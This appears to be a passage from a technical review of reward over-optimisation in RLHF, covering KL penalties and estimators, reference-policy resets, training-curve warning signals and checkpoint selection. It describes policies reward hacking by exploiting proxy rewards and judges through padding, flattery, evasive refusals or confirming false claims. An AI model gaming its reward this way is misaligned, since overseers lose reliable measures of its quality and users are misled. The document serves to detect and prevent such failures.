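To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for what a policy writes.

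Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy could raise the reward far more with the same divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring responses.

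This is reassuring about the worst case, at least for these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails also haven't prevented over-optimisation in practice. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the other condition, independence, doesn't hold. In real reward models, the size of the error depends on the response, so optimising for high scores can favour responses that are both overrated and bad.

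Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do this. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the score's error has a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses are scored without error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the required score rises, the expected quality falls back to the average, even though every tail is light.

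The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a run with a fixed λ would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might allow real improvement. They worry more about hard limits on KL divergence and about controllers like Ziegler and colleagues'. If the KL divergence can't grow, the policy can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere to compensate. They support this argument with a simple model but don't prove it.

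### A penalty can push the wrong way

So far, the KL divergence has been a known number. In practice, nobody can add up the log-ratios of all possible responses, so implementations estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens. Let w = π_ref/π be the ratio of the two probabilities for a sampled token. There are three common estimators:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

The k1 estimator is the plain log-ratio. It is right on average but noisy, and it is negative for some tokens. The k3 estimator is also right on average, but it is never negative and usually varies less. The k2 estimator is slightly wrong on average.

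Even an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can produce the wrong penalty, depending on how it is used. PPO-based RLHF traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, but some implementations add it to the loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that this second approach usually gives the wrong gradient, so training doesn't enforce the intended penalty. The divergence depends on both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the log-ratio.

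A choice between two tokens shows the problem. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is 0.19 nats. If the policy makes the common token more probable, the divergence should rise at an initial rate of 1.39 nats per unit of probability, and the penalty should counteract the change accordingly.

| Estimator | Value, common token | Value, rare token | Average | Slope when in the reward | Slope when in the loss |
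|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 1.39 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | −0.49 | 1.88 |

With k1 in the loss, the two tokens' gradients cancel, so the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With k3 in the reward, the penalty is 0.58 for the rare token and only 0.10 for the common one, so training makes the rare token rarer and moves the policy further from the reference. The average of k2 is not the true KL, but its gradient is exactly right when k2 is in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2.

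Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with λ between 0.05 and 1. Several runs became unstable with k1 in the loss, and every run collapsed partly or completely with k3 in the reward. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, its average advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task.

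In both stable arrangements, a smaller λ gave better results. This is weak evidence about how large λ should be in RLHF, because a program checked the answers and there was no learned reward model to over-optimise. The experiments also used a simpler algorithm than PPO. But the errors in the gradient don't depend on where the reward comes from. The traditional PPO arrangement, k1 in the reward, is correct. k3 in the loss is popular with GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value function. Using the same λ in both kinds of implementation therefore gives different penalties.

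None of these arrangements is exactly right when the samples come from an older version of the policy. The samples are slightly out of date in ordinary PPO, which makes several passes over each batch, and much more so in systems that generate responses and update the policy in parallel. When Shah and colleagues trained models in parallel, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still kept training stable in cases where runs without a penalty were unstable.

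A faulty KL penalty can also distort the KL estimate that should reveal the fault. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a run on a diffusion language model, which doesn't write its text strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the policy drifted unconstrained. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so a large and lasting negative estimate points to a fault in the estimator or the sampling. The falling curve could otherwise be mistaken for a policy returning to its reference.

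### Resetting the reference policy

Some teams periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. But each reset sets the measured KL divergence back to zero.

If the reward stays the same and each stage reaches its optimum, the effect is easy to calculate. Every stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/λ) once more, so k stages with a coefficient of λ end at the same policy as a single run with λ/k. In the toy example, λ = 0.5 was a fairly safe choice, with a true quality of 0.40. Five stages with that λ and a reset after each one give the following:

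| Stage | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5.44 | 1.79 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 6.61 | 1.97 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

From the second stage on, the KL divergence from the latest reference falls because the policy has fewer ordinary responses left to replace with overrated ones. By the end, the divergence is close to zero.

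Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in a real model in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to do research tasks. In each round, the model wrote its own rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and a judge model scored its answers against them. Each round started from the previous round's final policy, and the researchers deliberately continued past their usual stopping point. The task score is an average over three research benchmarks.

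| Round | Final KL | Average internal reward | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.66 | 22.7 |

In the fourth round, the model wrote fluent but off-topic answers, and its scores on two of the three benchmarks fell by 88%. Yet the internal reward was the highest so far and the KL divergence the lowest. Mei and colleagues explain that the KL figure measured the distance from the immediately preceding policy, not from the original model, and call it "a poor stopping criterion". In a fifth round, training broke down altogether and the divergence jumped to a maximum of 0.742, but the task score had collapsed a round earlier.

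The rubrics changed between rounds, so the reward wasn't constant, unlike in the toy example. The penalty was also weak, with λ at 0.001. But the blind spot doesn't depend on either detail. A team that resets its reference policy can easily avoid it by keeping a frozen copy of the original and also measuring the KL divergence from that copy.

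## Which signals give warning during a run?

A PPO run produces many measurements besides the proxy reward, and most are very easy to record. Several change when a policy is over-optimised, but many of the same changes also happen in healthy runs. These signals are therefore more useful for deciding when to check the outputs than for showing that the outputs have got worse.

### The curves that moved when quality fell

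Zheng and colleagues wanted to monitor training without having people or GPT-4 judge every checkpoint. They kept optimising a policy with plain PPO, without the constraints they later recommended, and looked for training curves that would have revealed the over-optimisation. The policy had 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on a million filtered instructions. The PPO prompts came from 20,000 helpfulness and 8,000 harmfulness queries, and each batch contained 128 responses.

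This was the run whose reward and loss looked healthy even as the win rate against the reference policy fell. Four other measurements were more informative:

- KL divergence from the reference policy rose.
- Responses became longer.
- Perplexity fell.
- The distribution of reward scores developed a long tail.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about the text it writes. For a response of T tokens it is

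PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ).

If the policy gives every token it writes a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. At 0.8 it is 1.25. A falling perplexity therefore means that the policy is giving higher probability to the tokens it writes, as it would if it had settled into a fixed pattern. However, one caption in the paper describes "consistent upward trends across metrics" in a run that seemed to be heading for the same failure, which doesn't fit a falling perplexity unless the caption refers only to the other curves.

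Perplexity also helps to explain a change in KL divergence. If both models score the same sampled responses, then

KL per token = ln( PPL under the reference policy / PPL under the policy ).

Suppose the policy and the reference policy both start with a perplexity of 4 on the policy's samples. If the policy's perplexity falls to 2 and the reference policy's falls to 2.5, the KL divergence is ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats per token, and the policy has narrowed to text that is also easy to predict under the reference policy. If the policy's perplexity stays at 4 and the reference policy's rises to 5, the KL divergence is also 0.22, but the policy's text is as varied as before and less likely under the reference policy. Distinguishing these cases requires the perplexities as well as the KL curve, and a run with a KL penalty already computes the log-probabilities needed to calculate them.

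Zheng and colleagues examined the reward tail by scoring responses to held-out prompts similar to the training prompts. The reward distribution kept the same shape while training was stable and developed the tail only after the policy had gone wrong. The tail is therefore a late warning, and they argued that the best policy must come from an earlier stage.

The upper tail of the scores can give an early warning. In the earlier toy example, overrated responses make up more than 1% of the output from about round 13. The 99th percentile of the scores then jumps from 1 to 2, long before true quality peaks at around round 29. But excellent responses can also score high, so the jump only shows which responses to read first.

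### Healthy runs move the same curves

Zheng and colleagues compared many versions of PPO, including the ones that stayed stable. Early in training, response length and perplexity changed in much the same way in all of them, so the researchers couldn't have used an early rise in length to predict which runs would fail. They suspected that a bias in the reward model caused these shared changes.

Huang and colleagues report a clearer case in which growing response length was a false alarm. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports a win rate corrected for length. Average length rose by 36%, from 2,218 to 3,012, while the corrected win rate rose from 15.5% to 22.7%. A team that stopped training whenever responses became a third longer would have missed this improvement.

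KL divergence can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with RLOO, another relative of PPO without a value function. With their modified reward model, the policy moved further from the reference than with an ordinary one, but it also had a higher corrected win rate (34.5% compared with 28.4%). A KL level that signalled trouble with one reward model may therefore be harmless with another.

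Zheng and colleagues reported that their metrics could reveal serious deviations, but that it was hard to tell apart two policies of similar ability. They listed the lack of a better performance indicator as a limitation of their work.

### Outliers in the reward model's latent space

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how a reward model represents a response, rather than surface features such as length and perplexity. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that vector alone. Training favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises them for carrying other information about the text. These vectors form the model's latent space.

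To monitor a run, the researchers compare the policy's vectors with those of the reference policy:

1. InfoRM converts a set of responses from each policy into vectors.
2. The reference policy's vectors supply a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.
3. For each of the policy's responses, with vector s, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
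4. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that an ordinary reference response would be at least this far from the mean.
5. They flag responses with p below 0.01. The flagged share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

Mahalanobis distance treats a deviation as large if the reference policy's responses vary little in that direction. If two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, a deviation of 1 from the mean gives d² = 1 along the first and d² = 25 along the second. In two dimensions, p = e^(−d²/2), so a test with a threshold of p < 0.01 flags any response with d² above 9.2, which here includes only the second deviation.

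| Deviation from the mean | Ordinary distance | d² | p | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2) | 2.0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.08 | No |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 0.000002 | Yes |

The second response is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations out in the narrow direction. In tests on responses from Llama 2 7B, neither ordinary distance nor cosine distance clearly separated the bad responses.

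### How many false alarms to expect

A threshold of 0.01 means that the test should flag about 1% of ordinary responses. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary responses, it should flag 10, give or take about 3, so a MOP between roughly 0.4% and 1.6% is indistinguishable from no change. Individual flags are unreliable while bad responses are rare. If the test catches every bad response, about half the flags are false alarms when 1% of responses are bad, compared with only about 4% when 20% are bad.

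The true false-alarm rate can be higher than 1%. Miao and colleagues discard the most unusual reference responses so that the rest look more like a normal distribution, and this shrinks the estimated covariance. In the two-dimensional example, discarding the outermost 5% would double the rate to about 2%. A team can measure its own rate by running the test on a second set of responses from the reference policy.

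A more serious problem is that the test measures how unusual a response is, and good responses can be unusual too. Small shifts add up over many dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the cut-off for d² is about 168. If training moved every response by half a standard deviation in each dimension, the test would flag about a third of them, whether they had become better or worse. The method therefore relies on the empirical claim that useful training leaves InfoRM's vectors roughly where they were.

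Miao and colleagues' experiments support this claim for the failures they looked for. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. The hacked responses were consistently outliers, while the other responses stayed close to the reference policy's. In runs against an ordinary reward model, MOP started low, then rose sharply. The win rate, also judged by GPT-4, fell late in the same runs.

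The test works only with InfoRM's vectors. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. A team can train the policy with another reward model, as Miao and colleagues did in some runs, but it must also train InfoRM and run it on the responses being monitored.

### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

A cheaper detector uses the policy's own internal state. A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes in a vector for every token (its hidden state) and puts out a new one. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define a layer's energy loss as

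ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the vector. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (2, −1, 0.5), the energy loss is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. For a whole response, they average over its tokens.

Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually throughout PPO in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarisation. Responses from the trained policies generally had higher energy loss than the reference policy's, and hacked responses had the highest. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns. Since a gradual rise is normal, only an excessive rise is a warning, but there is no standard cutoff for "excessive". The size of the vectors also differs between models, so each team would have to find its own threshold.

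The researchers offer a theorem to explain the pattern. It bounds the mutual information between prompt and response, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average size of the layer's output minus the average size of its input. They argue that a higher energy loss lowers this bound as long as the loss stays below −α. But α is simply minus the average energy loss, so the expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss. If every response's energy loss rose by the same amount, α would fall by that amount and the bound would stay where it was. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a higher average should be a warning, and the case for the detector rests on the experiments.

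One of those experiments used a measure that could be a useful signal in its own right. To find out how much a response depends on its prompt, the researchers compared its perplexity with and without the prompt:

dependence = (PPL without prompt − PPL with prompt) / PPL without prompt.

A specific answer might have a perplexity of 10 without the prompt and 4 with it, a relative drop of 0.6, while a stock refusal might go from 5 to 4.5, a drop of only 0.1. Responses with excessive energy loss scored low on this measure. It needs only one extra pass through a language model, and it is easier to interpret than energy loss because a lower score means the answers have become more generic.

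### Similarity between hidden states

Huang and colleagues compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses, each labelled by people as preferred or rejected. Two responses with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Responses with more similar hidden states also received closer scores from the reward model.

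The policy's hidden states therefore contain information about preferences. Huang and colleagues used this information to improve the reward model during training rather than to detect over-optimisation, and it isn't obvious how it could serve as a warning signal. The similarities correlate with both human labels and reward scores, but these disagree in an over-optimised run, and the experiment doesn't show which the similarities would then correlate with.

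Their paper also points to a simpler signal, the spread of reward scores among responses to the same prompt. Late in training, these responses became more alike, and the reward model gave them nearly identical scores. A shrinking spread is a sign that the policy's output is narrowing, although a policy that has learned to answer every prompt well would produce the same pattern.

### Over-optimisation or collapse?

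Over-optimisation and the collapse that follows overly large updates need different responses. Smaller updates may prevent a collapse, but they only delay over-optimisation. The ordinary training curves, including the loss of the value function (or critic), usually show which of the two is happening.

| Signal | Over-optimisation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Keeps rising | Drops |
| Critic loss | Stays low or converges | Jumps |
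| Response length | Often drifts upwards | Suddenly very short, or running to the limit |
| Text | Fluent, but padded, repetitive or evasive | Broken or unfinished |

The critic loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. It jumps after a bad update because the critic is still predicting the rewards of the earlier policy. If the critic predicts 1.6 and the response earns 1.4, the loss is 0.04. If a bad update then leaves the policy writing responses that earn −1, the loss is 6.76 until the critic adjusts. In over-optimisation the reward climbs slowly, so the critic can adjust as the reward changes.

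A change in the probability of the token that ends a response can make answers very short or leave them unfinished. Suppose this probability is the same after every token. At 1/300, the average response is about 300 tokens long. An update that raises it to 1/20 cuts the average to 20 tokens, while one that lowers it to 1/3,000 leaves about 84% of responses unfinished at a limit of 512 tokens. Over-optimisation can also produce unfinished answers if a reward for length gradually pushes them up to the limit, so the speed of the change matters as well as its direction.

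A jump in critic loss at the start of a run is less worrying. Zheng and colleagues saw early fluctuations at every KL penalty they tried, and attributed early instability to the critic, which has not yet learned its task. Training the critic before PPO made the runs more stable. Replacing the reward model partway through can also cause a jump, because the new scores may be on a different scale.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the model collapsed when they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model. The model's language ability deteriorated severely, and its responses earned lower rewards than those of a fine-tuned policy.

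### What the signals miss

Some serious failures barely move length, perplexity or KL divergence. Suppose that users sometimes ask the policy to confirm a false claim. The reference policy answers "No" with probability 0.9 and "Yes" with probability 0.1. Training reverses these probabilities, so the policy now misleads most of these users. The more likely answer still has probability 0.9, so length and perplexity stay the same if the explanations that follow are equally long and predictable. The KL divergence on these prompts is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, but if they make up 2% of all prompts, the average rises by only 0.035 nats.

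Tracking response length also doesn't detect excessive caution. When Miao and colleagues added a length penalty to PPO in their energy-loss experiments, training became more stable, but the win rate still fell in the later stages. They attributed the fall to failures such as needless refusals, which don't depend on length.

The internal-state detectors might catch some of these cases, but the evidence covers only a narrow set of failures. Researchers have tested two of the three detectors, MOP and energy loss, as alarms. On dialogue, both tests used labels from GPT-4, which looked for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. The labels didn't cover flattery or convincing falsehoods, so a detector could match them perfectly and miss both. GPT-4 also supplied the win rates that showed when quality fell.

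For summaries, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify hacked responses from simple instructions, so they tested energy loss against the outliers InfoRM flagged. The results show that the two detectors agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human judgement.

Two annotators checked some of the labels and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of 200 dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of 200 summaries. They worked from the same descriptions of hacking, so the check doesn't cover other failures. High agreement can also hide missed cases. If only 5 of the 200 dialogue responses had been hacked, a labeller that called every response normal would have agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of them.

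Both teams later used their detectors as training penalties. Training then rewards the policy for keeping the measurement low by any means, so the measurement is no longer an independent warning.

| Signal | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original reference policy | None if the run already computes it | Large overall changes | Rare exploits, and whether a change is good or bad |
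| Response length | None | Padding | Needless refusals, flattery and false claims |
| Perplexity | None | Fixed, repetitive wording | Worse content written with the same confidence |
| Tail of the reward distribution | None | A small group of responses with unusually high scores | Flaws that raise many scores slightly |
| Drop in reward, jump in critic loss, unfinished answers | None | Collapse | Most over-optimisation |
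| Mahalanobis Outlier Probability | Training InfoRM and running it on each monitored response | Repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance | Bad responses that resemble ordinary ones to InfoRM; may also flag improvements |
| Energy loss | Very little | Much the same failures, on the models tested | Unknown for flattery and falsehoods; has no standard threshold |
| Dependence on the prompt | One extra pass per response | Generic answers | Answers that are specific but wrong |
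| Hidden-state similarity | Storing and comparing hidden states | Differences that track preference labels | Unknown, because its test didn't cover over-optimisation |

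## How should one decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep?

Stopping a run saves compute, but the quality of the resulting model depends on which checkpoint the team keeps. A team that saves checkpoints can let a run pass its peak in quality and then go back to an earlier one. To choose one, it has to compare checkpoints on a measure that training doesn't optimise, and neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than the noise in that measure.

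### A procedure

1. Before training, choose a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model used in PPO.
2. Set aside two groups of prompts that PPO won't see, one for tracking the run and one for a final check. Fix the judge, its instructions and the sampling settings too.
3. Choose the evaluation interval, and save a checkpoint at every evaluation.
4. Write down the stopping rule and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. For example, stop after two successive declines in win rate, and keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate. If an earlier checkpoint is within one standard error of it, keep the earlier one, because stopping early usually costs less than stopping late.
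5. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the reference policy and with the last checkpoint, using the second group of prompts. Report this result, not the score that led to the choice.

Small changes in evaluation settings can affect a score more than the choice of checkpoint. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, reports two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, in which average accuracy was 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma lists several settings that may have differed, such as the tool description and the method of extracting answers, but hasn't found the cause.

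Evaluations can be fairly far apart. On Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, if checkpoints are spaced a third of the peak distance apart, one of them is always within a sixth of that distance from the peak and has at least 98.5% of the peak gain. A team with a fixed budget for judgements will therefore usually learn more from extra comparisons at each checkpoint than from extra checkpoints.

### Which measure of quality?

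Human comparisons are the most direct measure of what RLHF is meant to improve, but they are expensive, and judges in a hurry can approve wrong answers. One compromise is to track the run with a cheaper measure and save human comparisons for the final check.

A language model acting as a judge can compare hundreds of responses at every checkpoint. But it may share some of the reward model's biases, such as a preference for long answers, in which case it will keep scoring checkpoints favourably after people would have stopped.

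A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, requires even fewer resources. It helps with errors that the first reward model picked up by chance from its training sample. It doesn't help much with errors that both samples would cause, and every comparison set aside for it leaves one fewer for training the reward model that PPO uses.

Capability tests, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, have known answers. They can show that the policy has lost a skill, but not that it has become flattering or evasive.

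A measure needs more than held-out prompts to be independent of the training reward. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step, scores them all on the same held-out questions and keeps the one with the highest score. But the score is the training reward itself, so if the policy has learned to exploit that reward, this method will keep the checkpoint that exploits it most successfully.

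The same problem limits methods that use only training logs. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) ranks checkpoints by their recent training reward on the prompts where the policy was least certain. The models had up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics. For Qwen3-0.6B, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 50.8% on a 50-problem competition test, compared with 47.5% for the last checkpoint and 52.5% for the one with the highest validation reward. The score of the validation-based choice had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across training seeds, so these averages hardly separate the methods. The rewards in these experiments reflected whether answers were correct. With a learned reward model, errors in the rewards would also affect the ranking.

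### How many comparisons does it take?

If a policy wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The difference between two checkpoints contains the noise of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 3.5 points. A 5-point drop is then 1.4 standard errors. For that drop to equal two standard errors, √(0.5/n) must be 0.025, which requires n = 800 comparisons for each checkpoint.

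| Comparisons per checkpoint | Standard error of one win rate | Drop equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 points | 23.6 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

Even 800 comparisons per checkpoint are not enough to detect a 5-point drop reliably. Two standard errors is about 5 points at that sample size, so a team that waits for a measured drop that large will miss a real 5-point drop about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,600 comparisons per checkpoint.

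Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on another dataset. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks. A program checked the answers, so the misleading scores came from the small sample, not from a reward model or judge.

The PPO curve is flat near its peak, so a team doesn't need to find the peak exactly. If the win rate peaks 15 points above the reference policy, a checkpoint whose distance from that policy is 20% less than at the peak is only about 0.3 points worse than the best one. Detecting that difference would take over 200,000 comparisons per checkpoint.

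One way to compare two checkpoints more precisely for the same money is to test both on the same prompts, because hard prompts lower both scores together. If the checkpoints' results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 400 shared prompts are as informative as 800 separate ones for each checkpoint. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference question by question for this reason.

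Comparing two checkpoints directly reduces the number of comparisons further. Suppose the earlier checkpoint beats the reference policy 55% of the time and the later one 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier checkpoint should then beat the later one 55% of the time. With 400 direct comparisons, 55% is two standard errors above 50%. Comparing each checkpoint with the reference policy needed 800 comparisons per checkpoint, or 1,600 in total. Direct comparison suits a final choice between two candidates, while comparison with a fixed reference policy is more convenient for tracking a whole run.

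*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the models' answers. In paired comparisons, the answers typically contributed more noise, so averaging several answers per question can make the comparison much more precise. But answers to the same prompt are not independent, and counting them as if they were overstates the precision. Suppose 400 comparisons come from 100 prompts with four responses each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent, which raises the standard error from 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points.

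This mistake seems to be common. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones people usually report. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40–60%.

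### The best of several noisy scores is too high

Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good and each has a win rate based on 400 separate comparisons. The highest of eight independent normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest win rate will be about 3.6 points too high by luck. With 36 comparisons each, it will be about 12 points too high, similar to the 11 points by which Verma's trivia score fell. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the problem, because some of the luck then affects all the scores equally.

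Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect on 75 training runs, most of them on mathematics. They repeatedly split each test set in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

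More validation data helped a little. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on about 300 examples rather than 32 improved the result on new questions by 0.32 points. In a repeat with common-sense questions, using 1,024 examples rather than 32 improved it by 0.87 points. Even then, the researchers couldn't show that choosing a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

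These were supervised runs, in which accuracy typically varied by only 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints. Choosing a checkpoint should help much more in a badly over-optimised PPO run, where the last checkpoint can be far worse than the best. Still, the result is a good reason to include the last checkpoint in the final check. If the chosen checkpoint isn't clearly better than the last one on fresh prompts, the team has no evidence that the run was over-optimised.

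Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) points out that the bias can be useful when a team compares a new model with the previous winner on the data that picked the winner, because the winner's lucky score makes it harder for a worse model to replace it. In early stopping, the same bias makes a run look as if it has started to decline, because the best score so far is probably too high and the next checkpoint will tend to score lower even if quality hasn't changed.

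### A judge consulted repeatedly becomes a proxy

Choosing one of eight checkpoints by a judge's scores causes little overfitting to that judge. But a team may use the same judge to choose λ, the reward model, the training prompts and the random seed. Fifty runs with eight checkpoints each produce 400 candidates. If all 400 were equally good and each was scored on 400 comparisons, the top score would be about 7 points too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because information about the test leaks into the team's decisions even though no model trains on it.

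Fresh prompts correct for luck, but not for a bias in the judge. According to *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), if wrong outputs can satisfy the judge, "selection will find those outputs". For example, a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too, and the 400 candidates probably include some that are unusually long.

That paper tests a partial remedy in which the judge must answer the question itself before it sees the candidate's output, so a candidate can no longer win through presentation alone. But the optimiser began to reproduce the judge's answers, including the wrong ones, while the scores stayed high. On a task that the judge couldn't solve, the remedy made the results worse.

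*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends treating the judge's verdict as one input and basing the final decision on fixed checks that a model can't pass just by being persuasive. For code, these could be unit tests. Such checks are rarely possible for open-ended answers, so the final comparison should at least use a different judge from the one that guided development, preferably human evaluators.

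### Three stopping rules on an invented run

The run below is invented. Its true win rates against the reference policy follow Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, with a peak of 65% at 20 nats. The measured win rates add the noise expected from 400 comparisons. A real team would not see the last column.

| Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Measured win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
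| 1 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 1.20 | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.60 | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 36 | 1.90 | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| 5 | 56 | 2.10 | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| 6 | 80 | 2.25 | 60.5% | 59.2% |
| 7 | 109 | 2.30 | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| 8 | 142 | 2.32 | 51.5% | 50.8% |

A fixed KL limit keeps the last checkpoint whose KL divergence is below a chosen value. The reward-plateau rule stops training when the proxy reward rises by less than 0.1 between checkpoints, and keeps the latest one. The two-decline rule stops training when the measured win rate has fallen twice in a row, and keeps the checkpoint where it was highest.

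| Rule | Run ends at checkpoint | Checkpoint kept | True win rate | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit of 10 nats | 3 | 2 | 64.1% | 94% |
| KL limit of 100 nats | 7 | 6 | 59.2% | 61% |
| Reward plateau | 7 | 7 | 55.3% | 36% |
| Two successive declines | 6 | 2 | 64.1% | 94% |
| No early stopping | 8 | 8 | 50.8% | 5% |

The KL limit works well at 10 nats and badly at 100, and nothing in the KL column shows which limit is right.

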